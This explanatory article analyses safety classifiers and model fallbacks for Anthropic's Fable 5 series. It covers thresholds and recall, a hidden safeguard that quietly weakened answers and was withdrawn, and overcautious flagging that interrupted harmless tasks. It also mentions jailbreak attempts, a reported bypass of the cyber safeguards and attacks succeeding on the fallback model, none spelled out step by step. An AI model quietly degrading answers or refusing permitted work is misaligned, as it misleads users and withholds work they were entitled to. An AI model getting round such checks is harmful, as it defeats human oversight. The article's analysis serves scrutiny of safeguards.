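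The fallback also reduces the downside of a wide margin, because an answer from Opus is usually better than a refusal. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, and a needless fallback is only 0.3 times as bad. Under the cost rule for thresholds, the system should refuse at a 0.99% probability of harm but fall back at 0.30%. The fallback works only if the weaker model can't provide the dangerous help.

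A wide margin gives some protection against jailbreaks too. Suppose a harmful request scores 0.98, and an attacker finds wording that lowers the score to 0.27. The request would pass at a threshold of 0.5, but a threshold of 0.1 would still catch it.

The classifiers appeared hard to get past in the launch tests. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug-bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. One outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its single-message requests for harmful cyber help, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic didn't give the number of requests in that test, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for recall.

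### The safeguard that users couldn't see

When Fable 5 detected a request about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, a different kind of safeguard was meant to weaken its answer without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes a passage saying that the methods included changing the prompt, altering the model's activations and adding a small trained component.

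In a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), Anthropic estimated that Fable 5 would weaken its answers for about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share could be much higher for those organisations. If they made up 0.1% of traffic and received all the weakened answers, Fable 5 would have weakened 30% of the answers they got.

The objections began within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected several in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety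 to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, feared that the policy would also hold back people applying AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

Anthropic reversed the decision the next day and apologised, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like the others. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes time to make one robust enough. An invisible safeguard could cover a narrower range of requests and ship quickly with few false positives.

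The point about probing is sound, because an attacker learns one of the classifier's labels from each notice. But when the intervention is hidden, a user who gets a weakened answer can't tell it from an ordinary bad one, so they can't report a false positive or switch to another model. They may also build on code that is worse than it should be. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction on AI development altogether.

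### What retraining changed, and what Anthropic measured

On June 12, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It argued that the bypass had reached only the safety margin and that weaker models could do the same things. It still trained a new classifier, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

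In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution with experts' advice, generated new training data from it and retrained the classifier, following the method in *Constitutional Classifiers*. *Made with Fable 5.1*, which Anthropic published in September, describes changes to the cyber safeguards.

| Update | Figure in the announcement | Missing from the announcement |
|---|---|---|
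| July, cyber | The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases | The number of cases, and the increase in harmless coding requests flagged |
| August, biology | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in Anthropic's testing | Recall on harmful and dual-use requests, before and after |
| September, cyber | About 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | Recall, and how much of the fall came from changing the rules |

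The July figure, also reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), is recall on a single known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier handles attacks it wasn't trained to stop. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that Fable 5 scored about 10 points lower on one outside benchmark than in June. More fallbacks would explain such a drop, but a benchmark score can't show how many of them were mistakes.

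The August figure, an 85% reduction in fallbacks, doesn't measure recall. Suppose 10,000 biology requests fell back under the old classifier, 100 of them dangerous, and 1,500 fall back under the new one. The 1,500 could include all 100 dangerous requests or only 50, and the reduction would still be 85%. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use content, but gives no rate. It also says the classifier draws finer distinctions, and its diagram shows the boundary moving to allow more requests. Finer distinctions can reduce false alarms without lowering recall, but moving the boundary alone to allow more requests usually lowers recall too.

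In August, Anthropic described the 85% as the fall in all biology-related fallbacks, but in September it described it as the fall in flags on harmless, elementary biology and medical questions. The two falls would differ if many of the original fallbacks were for dual-use research, which the classifier is still meant to stop. For example, if a fifth of the original fallbacks were for dual-use research and all of those remained, an 85% fall in the rest would reduce the total by 68%.

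Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that users had complained about harmless requests triggering the safeguards and sessions stopping partway through a task. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the launch settings "a little too trigger-happy".

The September figure also partly reflects a change of policy. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, which the earlier safeguards blocked, but it is still not allowed to write code to exploit them. Some of the interventions that no longer happen would therefore have been correct under the old rules.

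That release offers a rare measurement of how much the safeguards reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%. In a developer's blog post, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that interrupted tasks unrelated to hacking. If the safeguards caused the whole gap, they must have affected at least 5.1% of the tasks, and probably more, since Opus 4.8 took over the flagged tasks and would have solved some of them. Chance variation between runs could also account for part of the gap.

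paddo also points out that, in the attack tests in Anthropic's system card, every successful attack happened while the fallback model was running. A false alarm can therefore do more than lower the quality of an answer, because it can move a conversation to a model that is easier to attack.

### The rules for Fable 5.2

Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, keeps the arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it has strong cyber and biology safeguards, and organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* sets out what happens to each kind of request:

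| Flagged request | Response |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology, toxicology and drug design | Opus 5 answers |
| A narrow set of frontier AI development tasks | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Blocked, with no fallback |

In Claude's apps, users see a notice and a label with the name of the model that answered. If they turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Developers who use Claude through its API have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, a blocked request stops.

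The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text the user didn't write can trigger a fallback. After a fallback, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches it back, and the same text may then trigger the classifiers again. One false alarm can therefore send many messages to Opus. If 5% of 20-message conversations have a false alarm at a random point and nobody switches back, the classifiers flag 0.25% of messages, but Opus answers about 2.6% of all messages.

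A request that falls back to Opus then passes through Opus's own classifiers, which can also block it. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 uses a two-stage cascade that starts with a probe.

Anthropic still advises against using Fable models for professional biology research or drug development, and tells users to expect frequent fallbacks in cybersecurity work. It also charges for a request blocked before any answer appears if the biology, distillation or AI development classifier flagged it. Anthropic says these three classifiers had the lowest false-positive rates of its classifiers as of September 2026, but doesn't give the rates.
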